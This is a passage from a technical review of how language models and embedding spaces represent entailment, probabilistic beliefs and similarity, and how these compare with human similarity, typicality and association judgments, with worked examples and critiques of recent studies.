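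More recent studies remove the original copy, so the model has to infer what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times as good at catching wrong entries as at catching omissions. A frontier model appeared more balanced, but it also proposed more additions to complete lists, and its rate of finding real omissions was not clearly higher than its rate of false alarms.

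Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar gap in medicine. They made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked models to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, depending on the task setup, but in 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions barely helped. The lead author works for a company that sells evaluation tools, but the researchers have released the benchmark and all the models' judgements.

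Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The list specifies what the note should contain, so each check is for a particular fact. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods failed when the note had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact under another heading.

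## Entailment, probability and the limits of similarity for inference

To check a clinical note for a particular fact, a model has to decide whether the note entails that fact, meaning that the note couldn't be true without it. Entailment has a direction and cosine similarity doesn't, which leads to a short argument:

1. "Dog" entails "animal", but "animal" doesn't entail "dog".
2. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order.
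3. A rule that uses only the cosine therefore gives the same answer to "does dog entail animal?" and "does animal entail dog?"
4. So one of its two answers is wrong.

The argument is valid, and no choice of vectors can get around it. It applies equally to Euclidean distance, path length along a manifold and the causal inner product, which are all symmetric. (People's own similarity judgments aren't always symmetric, but these measures are.)

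Entailment is also transitive, but similarity may not be. A poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a poodle is an animal. Suppose two vectors count as similar if their cosine is at least 0.9. If three vectors in a plane point at 0°, 25° and 50°, each neighbouring pair is similar, with a cosine of 0.91, but the outer pair is not, with a cosine of 0.64.

However, the argument is about the cosine, and two vectors contain more information than the angle between them. For instance, if training made the vectors for general words shorter, we could say that one word entails another when their cosine is high and the second vector is shorter. We would need both conditions, because a rule based on length alone might say that "dog" entails "vehicle".

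A network can also compare two vectors asymmetrically. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another as aᵀMb, where a and b are the vectors of the second and first token and M is a learned matrix. If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), and M has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, then aᵀMb is 1 but bᵀMa is 0. The symmetry argument is therefore a serious problem for a system like CLIP, whose last step is a cosine, but not for a language model whose later layers can process both concepts.

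### Spaces trained for entailment

Researchers have designed several kinds of embedding in which entailment has a direction. Order embeddings give each concept a list of non-negative numbers, and one concept entails another if each of its numbers is at least as large as the other's corresponding number. If "animal" is (1, 2), "dog" is (3, 2) and "car" is (4, 1), then "dog" entails "animal" and "car" entails neither. Each concept is the corner of an unbounded region containing every point that would entail it. Any two such regions overlap, as those for "dog" and "car" do at (4, 2), so the space can't represent the fact that nothing is both a dog and a car.

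Box embeddings avoid this by giving each concept a box with limits on every side, so two boxes can be completely separate. Suppose "dog" is a 2-by-3 rectangle inside a 4-by-5 "animal" rectangle. Their overlap has an area of 6, which is 100% of the dog box but only 30% of the animal box, whose area is 20. To test whether "dog" entails "animal", we divide the overlap by the area of the dog box, because entailment requires the dog box to be inside the animal box.

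*PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio and interprets it as the probability of the second concept given the first. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same idea, but its formula for whether a lies in b appears to have the wrong denominator. The formula divides by the size of b, which would give 30% for "dog" in "animal" instead of the 100% that the survey's explanation requires.

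Boxes are hard to train in many dimensions because a box's volume is the product of its side lengths. If one box extends into another along 90% of each of its sides, the overlap is 81% of its area in two dimensions but only 0.003% of its volume in 100. When two boxes don't touch, moving one slightly usually leaves their overlap at zero, so there is no gradient to train on. The usual remedy is to treat the boxes' edges as random, which blurs them and gives separate boxes a small overlap.

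Hyperbolic embeddings use a curved space in which the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius. A tree of categories fits well because its number of branches can also grow exponentially with depth. General concepts go near the centre and specific ones further out. Hyperbolic distance is still symmetric, so it can't indicate the direction of entailment by itself. Hyperbolic cones add the direction by giving each concept a cone that opens away from the centre. One concept entails a second if the first lies inside the second's cone.

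Bhuiya and colleagues represented instructions for language models as boxes, so that the box for "write an adventure story" would lie inside the box for "write a story". They trained a sentence encoder to produce the centre and widths of each box, using about 200,000 examples. In one test, the encoder had to find a more specific version of a given instruction. The box model succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for ordinary vectors and 65.9% for a hyperbolic model that used distances rather than cones. Without entailment examples in training, the box model scored 68.7% and the vector model 62.7%, so the examples helped the box model more. This makes sense because the vector model could learn from them only that the two instructions were similar.

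### Concepts as regions in ordinary language models

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* argues that ordinary language models contain a structure similar to boxes or cones, even though they aren't trained to arrange their activations that way. The paper defines a concept by its attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, which divide activation space into a half where the attribute is present and a half where it is absent. A concept is the region where all its attributes are present. Adding an attribute cannot enlarge this region, so the region for birds that hunt lies inside the region for birds.

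The paper proves that such concepts form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that includes both and a broadest one included in both. This is true of any table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random, so the proof doesn't show that a model has learned anything about dogs or animals. Any evidence of that has to come from the experiments.

The experiments used five parts of WordNet and three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. GPT-4o proposed attributes and labelled which objects had them, and a linear method trained on those labels produced the directions. The directions identified attributes with average F1 scores of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions.

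To test entailment, the paper gives every concept a profile of attribute values and measures how fully one concept has the other's strong attributes. In an idealised case, an animal moves and eats, while a dog moves, eats, barks and has fur. The dog has both of the animal's attributes, but the animal has only two of the dog's four, so the score depends on the order in which the concepts are compared. The table shows how well such scores recovered the WordNet hierarchy from Llama 3.1 8B. The average-vector baseline uses centroids instead of trained directions.

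| Domain | Attribute directions (F1) | Average vectors (F1) | Random (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Food | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

The attribute directions also scored higher than the average vectors in the other two models, except for plants in Mistral 7B, where they scored 57.1 and the average vectors 60.5. These results show that a model's activations contain enough information about attributes to recover much of a hierarchy. The researchers supplied the attributes and the asymmetric formula, so the results don't show that the model uses regions to make inferences. Testing reversed pairs separately, such as "animal" in "dog", would help distinguish the direction of entailment from relatedness.

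The paper's examples of combining concepts look more like similarity than logic. A logical intersection should contain only things that belong to both categories. But the highest-ranked terms for the overlap of "dog" and "wolf" include "beagle" and "terrier", which are close to both categories without being wolves. Those for "horse" and "zebra" likewise include "pony", which isn't a zebra.

### Changing the conclusion of a sentence

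Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, tested whether language models represent only the answer or also the change in meaning that leads to it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,800 examples, 300 for each of six types of change to a hypothesis that originally followed from the premise. In one example, the premise is that a company hired three new engineers last month.

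| Change to "hired new engineers" | New hypothesis | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Did not hire new engineers | Contradiction |
| Antonym | Fired new engineers | Contradiction |
| Quantifier | Hired no new engineers | Contradiction |
| More specific term | Hired new software engineers | Neutral |
| Related category | Hired new designers | Neutral |
| More general term | Hired new staff | Neutral |

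The last label seems to be wrong. Engineers are staff, so a company that hired engineers did hire staff. The instructions for writing the examples contain the same mistake, since they required a neutral label whenever a general term replaced a specific one. Under that rule, "I saw a dog" doesn't entail "I saw an animal". The instructions also required a check that the new hypothesis no longer followed, which may have filtered out some of these cases, but the problem could affect up to a sixth of the data.

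For each example, Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the activation for the original hypothesis from the activation for the new one. For each type of change, they found the four directions along which these differences varied most, then trained a classifier on the differences projected onto those directions. In four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the classifier identified the type of change with 84.8 to 99.0% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 17% for guessing. Some of this success may come from the wording, since "not" and "no" are easy to detect without working out what follows from them.

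Adding these directions to the activations changed the answers of three of the four models. It had little effect on the answers of the fourth, Gemma 3 4B, although that model's directions were the most specific to each type of change. Clearly separated directions therefore did not guarantee that adding one would change the model's answer.

Where steering worked, the result is still compatible with the symmetry argument, because the activations came from the last token, after the model had processed both the premise and the hypothesis and could combine them. A model can treat the two sentences differently based on their positions and labels in the prompt, without storing entailment as a distance between two separate vectors. Swapping the premise and hypothesis would test this more directly, since hiring three engineers entails hiring engineers but not the reverse.

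### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Entailment is the extreme case of conditional probability. In the box example, the probability of "animal" given "dog" is 1, while the probability of "dog" given "animal" is 0.3. But most evidence is inconclusive, so a network that predicts well may need to represent how likely each of several possibilities is.

Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C, each of which produces its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time. After every letter, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. An observer who sees only the letters can calculate how likely each state is:

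| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any letter | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After seeing "a" | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After the state may have changed | 0.590 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| After seeing "b" | 0.242 | 0.674 | 0.084 |

The second row comes from multiplying the probability of each state by the probability that it produces "a", then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. The last row uses the same calculation for "b". Because each row adds up to 1, it is a point in a triangle (a simplex with three corners). At each corner one state is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. With n states, the possible beliefs fill a simplex with n corners.

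In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from known processes of this kind, including a three-state process called Mess3. They calculated the correct belief after each sequence and looked for a linear projection of the residual stream that matched it. For Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and the projected activations closely resembled it. Prediction error also tended to be lower when the match was better.

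The fractal shape alone would be weak evidence. We can get a fractal without calculating any probabilities if we give three letters vectors at the corners of a triangle and add up the vectors of recent letters, halving the weight at each step back. The match to the particular fractal that the process predicts is much more informative. The researchers fitted the projection to the correct beliefs, so the result shows that this geometry is linearly readable, but not that it dominates distances in the full activation space.

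Even in the triangle, the distance a belief moves doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Suppose there are only two possibilities, and a piece of evidence is eight times as likely under the first as under the second. It raises the first possibility's probability from 0.5 to 0.89, but from 0.99 only to 0.999, a shift less than one-fortieth as large.

Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for similar structure in a pretrained Llama model. They gave it sequences of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and the model had to infer the distribution's mean and spread from the numbers so far. The activations traced one curve when the mean varied and the spread stayed fixed, and another when the spread varied. When both varied, the activations formed a surface that wasn't the sum of the two curves, so the model's representations of mean and spread interact.

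A flat triangle and a curve are compatible accounts of how networks represent beliefs. In a simplex, the point halfway between two beliefs is an equal mixture of them. If one belief is "around 300" and the other is "around 500", each with a standard deviation of 50, the mixture has a standard deviation of 112 because it allows for both. The belief "around 400" is narrower, so it is a different point in the simplex. A path through narrow beliefs with different means therefore curves through the flat space of all probability distributions.

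Sarfati and colleagues found that steering an activation in a straight line from one mean to another also increased the spread of the model's predictions. Steering along the curve changed the mean with much less effect on the spread. This resembles the mixture example, but the explanation may be more complicated because the model's output step combines log-probabilities rather than probabilities. The work covers only numerical beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that continuous scales are harder to find for beliefs expressed in ordinary language.

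In both studies, the geometry represents the network's belief based on the evidence so far. The network has to update that belief by combining it with each new token, and the geometry doesn't explain how it does this.

### Adding rules from outside

Another approach leaves the detection of concepts to the network and gives the inference to a separate program. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, do this in three steps:

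1. They find SAE features that distinguish tokens labelled with a concept from other tokens, and combine them into a detector with a threshold.
2. When the detector's score passes the threshold, the system treats the concept as a true proposition.
3. A rule engine applies rules written by the user until nothing new follows. The system can then steer the language model towards the conclusions.

For example, with the rules "dog → mammal" and "mammal → animal", detecting a dog leads to "mammal" and then to "animal", but detecting only an animal leads to no further inference. The direction of inference comes entirely from the arrows, so reversing them would reverse the inferences even though the features stayed the same.

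Helff and colleagues tested the system on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that require one or more steps of deduction. They converted the rules in each puzzle into a form the engine could use.

| System | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ActivationReasoning | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 74.4% | 66.4% |

The combined system's accuracy stays constant because a rule engine carries out five steps as reliably as one. GPT-4o, now an old model, had to read the rules and carry out the deductions itself. The comparison shows the benefit of adding a rule engine, but it isn't evidence that Llama's activations contain the logic. Running the same engine on propositions found by simple word matching would show how much the activations contribute.

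Another of their tests shows that contribution more clearly. A model had to match a train's colours to a country's flag, but the descriptions used phrases such as "colored like a tomato" instead of "red". Gemma 2 9B got 25.7% right alone and 86.0% with the added system. Matching the word "red" would fail here, so the features must have supplied useful information about the colours. In a test on unsafe text, each rule had only one step, such as "terrorism → unsafe". Average accuracy rose from 57.9% with the best single SAE feature to 83.0% with small decision trees over several features, and most of this gain presumably came from better detection rather than logic.

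A system can also do the inference first and build a similarity space from the results. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) uses a language model to split an argument into premises and a conclusion and to rewrite the conclusion in a standard logical form. A second model, trained on entailment, checks which premises and consequences two arguments share. The similarity of the two arguments is a weighted average of the proportion of premises they share and the proportion of consequences they share.

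On 1,137 arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies, classifiers using these logical embeddings had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for OpenAI's embeddings. Heldring and Torres prove that the ideal version of their embedding loses no logical information, because two arguments get the same vector only if they are logically equivalent. In practice, though, the result depends on how well the two models have already analysed the arguments' logic.

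The similarity is still symmetric. For example, "the earth is round and blue" has four distinct consequences in their scheme: that it is round, that it is blue, that it is at least one of these, and that it is both. "The earth is round" has only one, which is also among those four. The two conclusions therefore have a similarity of 1/4 in either order, although only the longer one entails the other. Dividing the overlap by the size of the shorter list would give 1 and show the direction of entailment, as dividing by the smaller box did. But the embedding gives every argument a vector of length 1, so neither the vectors' lengths nor their cosine preserves the difference in list size.

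## Where activation geometry differs from human concepts

The cosine of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't represent the direction of entailment. People's similarity judgments can depend on the order. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati asked two groups of people to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, reversing the order of each pair for the second group. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. For example, North Korea seemed more similar to China than China did to North Korea. This could mean that human concepts don't fit into a geometric space, or only that the wording of a question changes what people compare.

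### Four ways to measure similarity in people

| Method | What people do | What researchers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Give a number, such as 1 to 7, for how similar two things are | Everyone uses the scale in the same way |
| Triplet | Pick the odd one out of three things, or the one of two words that is closer to a third | The other items shown are a fair sample of possible contexts |
| Feature list | List the properties of each thing | Things with more listed properties in common are more similar |
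| Free association | Say which words come to mind after a cue | Cues that bring similar words to mind have similar meanings |

Triplets need no rating scale, but they require many judgments. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) collected about 1.45 million judgments on 1,854 objects, covering roughly 0.13% of the more than one billion possible triplets. It treats the other objects in a triplet as a substitute for the many situations in which someone might encounter an object. For example, people pair a cat with a dog if the third object is a car, but if it is a lion, some people will pair the cat with the lion.

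Random guessing scores 33% when the task is to pick the odd one out of three and 50% when it is to choose between two words, so scores from the two kinds of triplet aren't comparable.

### Tversky's contrast model

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky proposed to replace distances with sets of features, by which he meant properties that a person attributes to a thing. His contrast model gives the similarity of A to B as

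s(A, B) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

A ∩ B is the set of features A and B share, A − B is the set only A has, and B − A is the set only B has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and in the simplest case it counts them. The weights θ, α and β can depend on the task.

Suppose A and B share 3 features, A has 1 of its own and B has 4. Shared features have weight 1, the first item's own features have weight α = 0.8, and the second item's have weight β = 0.2. The similarity of A to B is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.4, while the similarity of B to A is 3 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.4. The scores differ because the first item's own features count for more, and B has more of its own than A does. The order would make no difference if α and β were equal, or if A and B had equally many features of their own.

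The contrast model is less opposed to geometry than it looks. If we write each thing as a vector with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every other, the dot product counts the shared features and the squared length of a vector counts all of its features. The formula then becomes

s(A, B) = (θ + α + β)(a · b) − α‖a‖² − β‖b‖².

In the example, this gives 2 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, as before. The asymmetry comes entirely from the lengths of the vectors, which cosine similarity ignores, so the cosine is 0.57 in both directions.

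### Analogies and the triangle inequality

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route from x to z can't be longer than a route through y. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) tested whether people's judgments of analogies obey symmetry and the triangle inequality. In a vector space, two pairs of words are analogous if the step from the first word's vector to the second's is similar in both pairs, as with "man" and "woman" and "king" and "queen".

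Chen and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of relational similarity are symmetric by collecting about 50 ratings for each order of 500 comparisons between word pairs. The two orders received significantly different ratings in 77 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance. People rated the similarity of the relations at 4.76 out of 7 when they saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", but at only 2.36 when they saw the reverse order. The researchers suggest that the first pair determines which relation people look for. People who see "angry : smile" first may think that anger makes people reluctant to smile, much as exhaustion makes them reluctant to run. Those who see "exhausted : run" first may think instead that running causes exhaustion, whereas smiling doesn't cause anger.

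The test of the triangle inequality used twelve sets of three word pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". The first and second pairs share the relation of caring for someone, and the second and third share that of parent to offspring, but the first and third have no comparable relation in common. The 60 participants rated the first two kinds of analogy at 5.44 and 5.43 on average, and the third kind at 2.99. Word2vec and GloVe vectors showed no significant difference between the three kinds.

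Chen and colleagues conclude that better embeddings can't overcome these violations. That is right for the asymmetry, as long as the measure is symmetric, but less clear for the triangle inequality, because the ratings must first be converted to distances. Subtracting each rating from 7 gives distances of 1.56, 1.57 and 4.01, which violate the inequality, but subtracting from 8 gives 2.56, 2.57 and 5.01, which satisfy it. The result depends on whether a perfect analogy has a distance of 0 or 1, which the ratings don't determine.

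Vectors can also produce the same pattern. If the three steps point at 0°, 50° and 100° in a plane, their cosines are 0.64 for each neighbouring pair and −0.17 for the outer pair. The failure of word2vec and GloVe to match people's ratings therefore does not show that every vector space must fail.

### Weights that change with the comparison

A defender of geometric models can say that the space stays the same while people change how much weight they give each dimension. Suppose one dimension represents caring for someone and the other represents being a parent. "Nurse : patient" is then (1, 0), "mother : baby" is (1, 1) and "frog : tadpole" is (0, 1).

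When people compare the nurse with the mother, they may attend only to care, so the distance is 0. When they compare the mother with the frog, they may attend only to parenthood, so the distance is also 0. The nurse and the frog differ by 1 on both dimensions, so their distance is 1 for any weights that add up to 1. Each comparison uses an ordinary distance, but the three distances together violate the triangle inequality because 1 is greater than 0 + 0.

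Uprety and colleagues describe a similar explanation for the countries. Someone who reads "North Korea" first may think of its political system, which China partly shares. Someone who reads "China" first may think of its size and economy, which North Korea doesn't share.

This reply works, but it explains little if we can choose the weights after seeing the ratings, because some choice of weights will fit almost any ratings. A useful theory has to predict the weights from the context. Language models are at least suited to this, since the activation for a word depends on the text before it. Putting "nurse : patient" first could move the activation for "mother : baby" towards care. But an analyst who extracts one vector per word and uses it in every comparison will miss this effect.

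### Asymmetric answers from symmetric scores

A model can also give asymmetric answers without changing its vectors. Suppose "circle" has a score of 2 with each of "ellipse", "wheel" and "ring", and "ellipse" has a score of 0 with "wheel" and "ring". The score between "circle" and "ellipse" is the same in both directions, but the probabilities differ. To get each probability, we raise e to the power of the score and divide by the sum of these values for all three possible answers. Given "ellipse", the probability of "circle" is e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79. Given "circle", the probability of "ellipse" is only 1/3, because "wheel" and "ring" have the same score as "ellipse".

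Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles*, used probabilities of this kind to compare older models with people's free associations. For about 30,000 word pairs from the Small World of Words collection, they measured how much more often people said the second word after the first than the first after the second. They then correlated this asymmetry with the asymmetry in each model's probabilities.

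| Model | Average correlation with people's asymmetries |
|---|---|
| word2vec, one vector per word | 0.05 |
| word2vec, separate vectors for cue and response | 0.27 |
| GloVe | 0.41 |
| BERT-large, predicting hidden words in Wikipedia passages | 0.49 |

Both word2vec rows come from the same training, which produces two vectors for each word. Researchers usually discard one, but keeping both lets the similarity score depend on the order of the two words being compared. Some of the mismatch between the model's similarity scores and human judgments therefore comes from how researchers calculate similarity from its vectors.

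It is less clear whether language models show human-like asymmetry when asked directly. Uprety and colleagues repeated the country study with eight models, using three wordings and four temperatures (settings for how random the output is). They report that only nine of the 96 combinations showed the human order effect and lost it when the model saw both orders together, though their table lists eight. With a 5% threshold, about five of 96 tests would show the order effect by chance, so this is weak evidence that the models share the human asymmetry.

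### Choosing the closer of two words

For ordinary similarity, recent language models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models on 2,539 word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For the models, the researchers compared cosines at every layer, after subtracting the mean activation, and reported the layer that most often matched the majority choice. They also prompted the instruction-tuned models with the same question.

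| Model | Activations before instruction tuning | Activations after instruction tuning | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The models' activation scores are probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the best layer using the same triplets. Even so, the activations of a model with half a billion parameters matched people's choices well, while its written answers did worse than guessing. The model failed to answer like a person mostly because it couldn't do the answering task, not because its activations lacked human-like structure.

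The activations were much worse at predicting how strongly people agreed. We would expect people to agree more when the two words' distances to the third differed more, but the correlation between agreement and this difference was below 0.4 in every case. A model could rank two words correctly without its distances showing how clear the choice was to people.

Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes group words by association, while models more often group them by type. Most people thought "cat" was closer to "meow" than to "rat", but every model without instruction tuning placed it closer to "rat". People also paired "dryer" with "lint", while these models paired it with "dishwasher".

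They offer this only as a possibility, based on a short list of triplets on which all these models disagreed with most people. In another of their examples, people paired "surfboard" with "pier" and models paired it with "toothbrush", though a surfboard and a toothbrush are the same type of thing only in a loose sense. The difference would still make sense given how models learn, because "cat" and "rat" can replace each other in many sentences, while "cat" and "meow" usually play different roles in the same sentence. Neither choice is a mistake, since the question didn't specify which kind of similarity to use.

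### How much a task reveals about activations

Researchers can compare a language model's answers with its activations, whereas they can't directly compare people's answers with their underlying concepts. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for eight instruction-tuned models and 5,000 common English nouns, using over 17.5 million trials.

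In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue and 16 other nouns and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, each cue appeared once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model gave five associated words for a cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. For both tasks, two cues counted as similar if they led to similar sets of responses. The researchers used RSA to compare these similarities with the cosines between activations.

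| Compared with a model's activations | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Average activation similarities of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |

A model's free associations are a poor guide to its activations. The difference between tasks could therefore explain much of any mismatch between a person's free associations and a model's activations.

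Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the low figure to the task's open-ended responses. Two cues may have only a few responses in common, so most comparisons rest on very little data. In support of this explanation, free association matched the activations almost as well as forced choice did among each word's five nearest neighbours, with overlaps of 0.18 and 0.20. The gap grew with more distant neighbours, for which free associations rarely overlap.

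The layer where the model's activations best matched its forced choices also depended on the prompt. It was about 30% of the way through the layers when the model read a question about a word's meaning or the instructions for one of the tasks, and about 72% when the word's activations were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. A low score at a single layer may therefore reflect the choice of layer or prompt rather than a real difference in concepts.

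### Typicality and compression

Triplets of unrelated words hardly test how typical the members of a category seem to people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from more than 40 models with people's typicality ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories, drawn from three classic studies of the 1970s.

The researchers grouped each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured agreement between the clusters and the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that models look up for each token, and about 0.55 at the best later layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times larger. But for most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

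However, the main results for typicality come from the looked-up vectors, before any layer has processed them. A model might compute how typical a robin is only when it processes "robin" and "bird" together, so these results show more about the model's vocabulary than about how it uses categories.

Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of meaning. They score a way of grouping items by

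L = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how heavily distortion counts in the score. A lower score counts as a better compromise between complexity and distortion.

Suppose four animals lie along a line, with a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6. A clustering method would pair the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, for a distortion of 0.25. People would separate birds from mammals, for a distortion of 6.25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so if β is 1, the clusters score 1.25 and the human categories 7.25.

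The human categories score worse here only because people don't classify animals by their position on this line. The general comparison has the same weakness. The data from people are categories and ratings, which don't place items in a space, so measuring the distortion of a human category requires a model's vectors. The k-means clustering method chooses groups to reduce this same distortion, which gives it an advantage over categories that people formed for other reasons. The result is therefore weak evidence that people preserve meaning that models discard. It may show only that human categories depend on different features from the ones that most affect distances between a model's vectors.

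### Whether concepts cohere across tasks

If a single set of concepts lies behind people's answers, different tasks should reveal roughly the same similarities. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Dutch-speaking students in Belgium provided the feature lists, while workers recruited online in the United States provided the triplet judgments (18 people) and the ratings (10 people). The researchers also gave the same tasks to GPT-3 and, in part, to two of Google's FLAN models. The table shows how much of the variation in distances from one task could be explained by distances from the other.

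| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of concepts behind all three tasks, while a language model's concepts depend on the prompt. But most of GPT-3's incoherence came from the rating task, so it may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. Distances computed from its feature lists explained 89% of the variation in distances computed from people's feature lists, 78% for their triplets and 89% for their ratings. Distances computed from its ratings explained only 32%, 14% and 51% for the same three.

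The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, because the human results combine many people's answers, which averages out individual differences. It would be more informative to know whether one person's answers agree across tasks. The choice of concepts also makes high agreement easy, since any two spaces that put tools far from reptiles will have similar distances overall. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of concepts might give different results.

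The newer studies only partly support the claim. For Qwen 2.5 7B, activations and written answers both agreed with people 79% of the time, which suggests that larger models express their similarities more consistently. But the two methods could still disagree with each other on as many as 42% of the triplets, if they never made mistakes on the same ones. Schiekiera and colleagues found large differences between two tasks in eight models newer than GPT-3, but they had no human results on those tasks. People's free associations and forced choices might differ just as much, so these studies don't show whether newer models are less coherent than people.

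### Training on human judgments

A network can have the relevant information even when its activations don't match people's judgments. Linhardt and colleagues note that earlier work found only limited agreement between people and vision models, and that researchers have since adjusted such models using human similarity judgments.

Suppose a vision model represents each photograph with two coordinates, one for its background and one for whether it shows an animal. A dog on grass is (3, 1), a cat on a sofa is (0, 1) and a car on grass is (3, 0). The dog is 3 units from the cat but only 1 from the car, so the cat is the odd one out. If we shrink the first coordinate to a tenth of its size, the dog is 0.3 from the cat and still 1 from the car, so the odd one out is now the car, as most people would say. This change only gives more relative weight to the animal information the model already had.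 People seem to change their weights in a similar way from one comparison to another.

The larger version of the odd-one-out data, called THINGS, can be used to test such training. It contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), which uses brain data to guide training. In each triplet, the paper finds the two objects with the most similar activations and treats the third as the model's odd one out. It then measures how often the model agrees with people in 100 random samples of 10,000 responses.

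Random samples of judgments show how much a score depends on which judgments the researchers used, but not how well it would hold for new objects. This matters if a model has trained on such judgments. With 1,854 objects, each one appears in about 7,600 judgments on average, so triplets set aside for testing would usually contain objects the model saw in training. A stricter test would set aside whole objects or categories. It would also check whether the training changed how the model behaves on other tasks, because a learned adjustment can make distances match human judgments more closely even if the rest of the network never uses the adjusted distances.

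### Differences among people

People also differ from one another in their concepts. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, in three groups, in their own words and turned each definition into a vector with a sentence encoder. The average cosine between two people's definitions of the same concept ranged from about 0.57 for "plant" to 0.69 for "jacket". The average cosine between a definition of a rose and a definition of a jacket was 0.33. People agreed least about the broadest concept in each group, such as "plant" in the group with "flower" and "rose".

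Between 65% and 73% of the variation in the distances came from consistent differences between individuals, meaning that some people's definitions were far from nearly everyone else's. This could reflect unusual concepts, or simply vague or unusual wording. In a separate task, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept. They chose the one closer to their own definition 63.0% of the time and the one closer to someone else's definition 60.6% of the time. The definitions therefore carried some information specific to the individual, but most of their predictive value was shared. The sentence encoder had learned partly from human similarity judgments, so the study can't independently confirm that the encoder's geometry matches human concepts.

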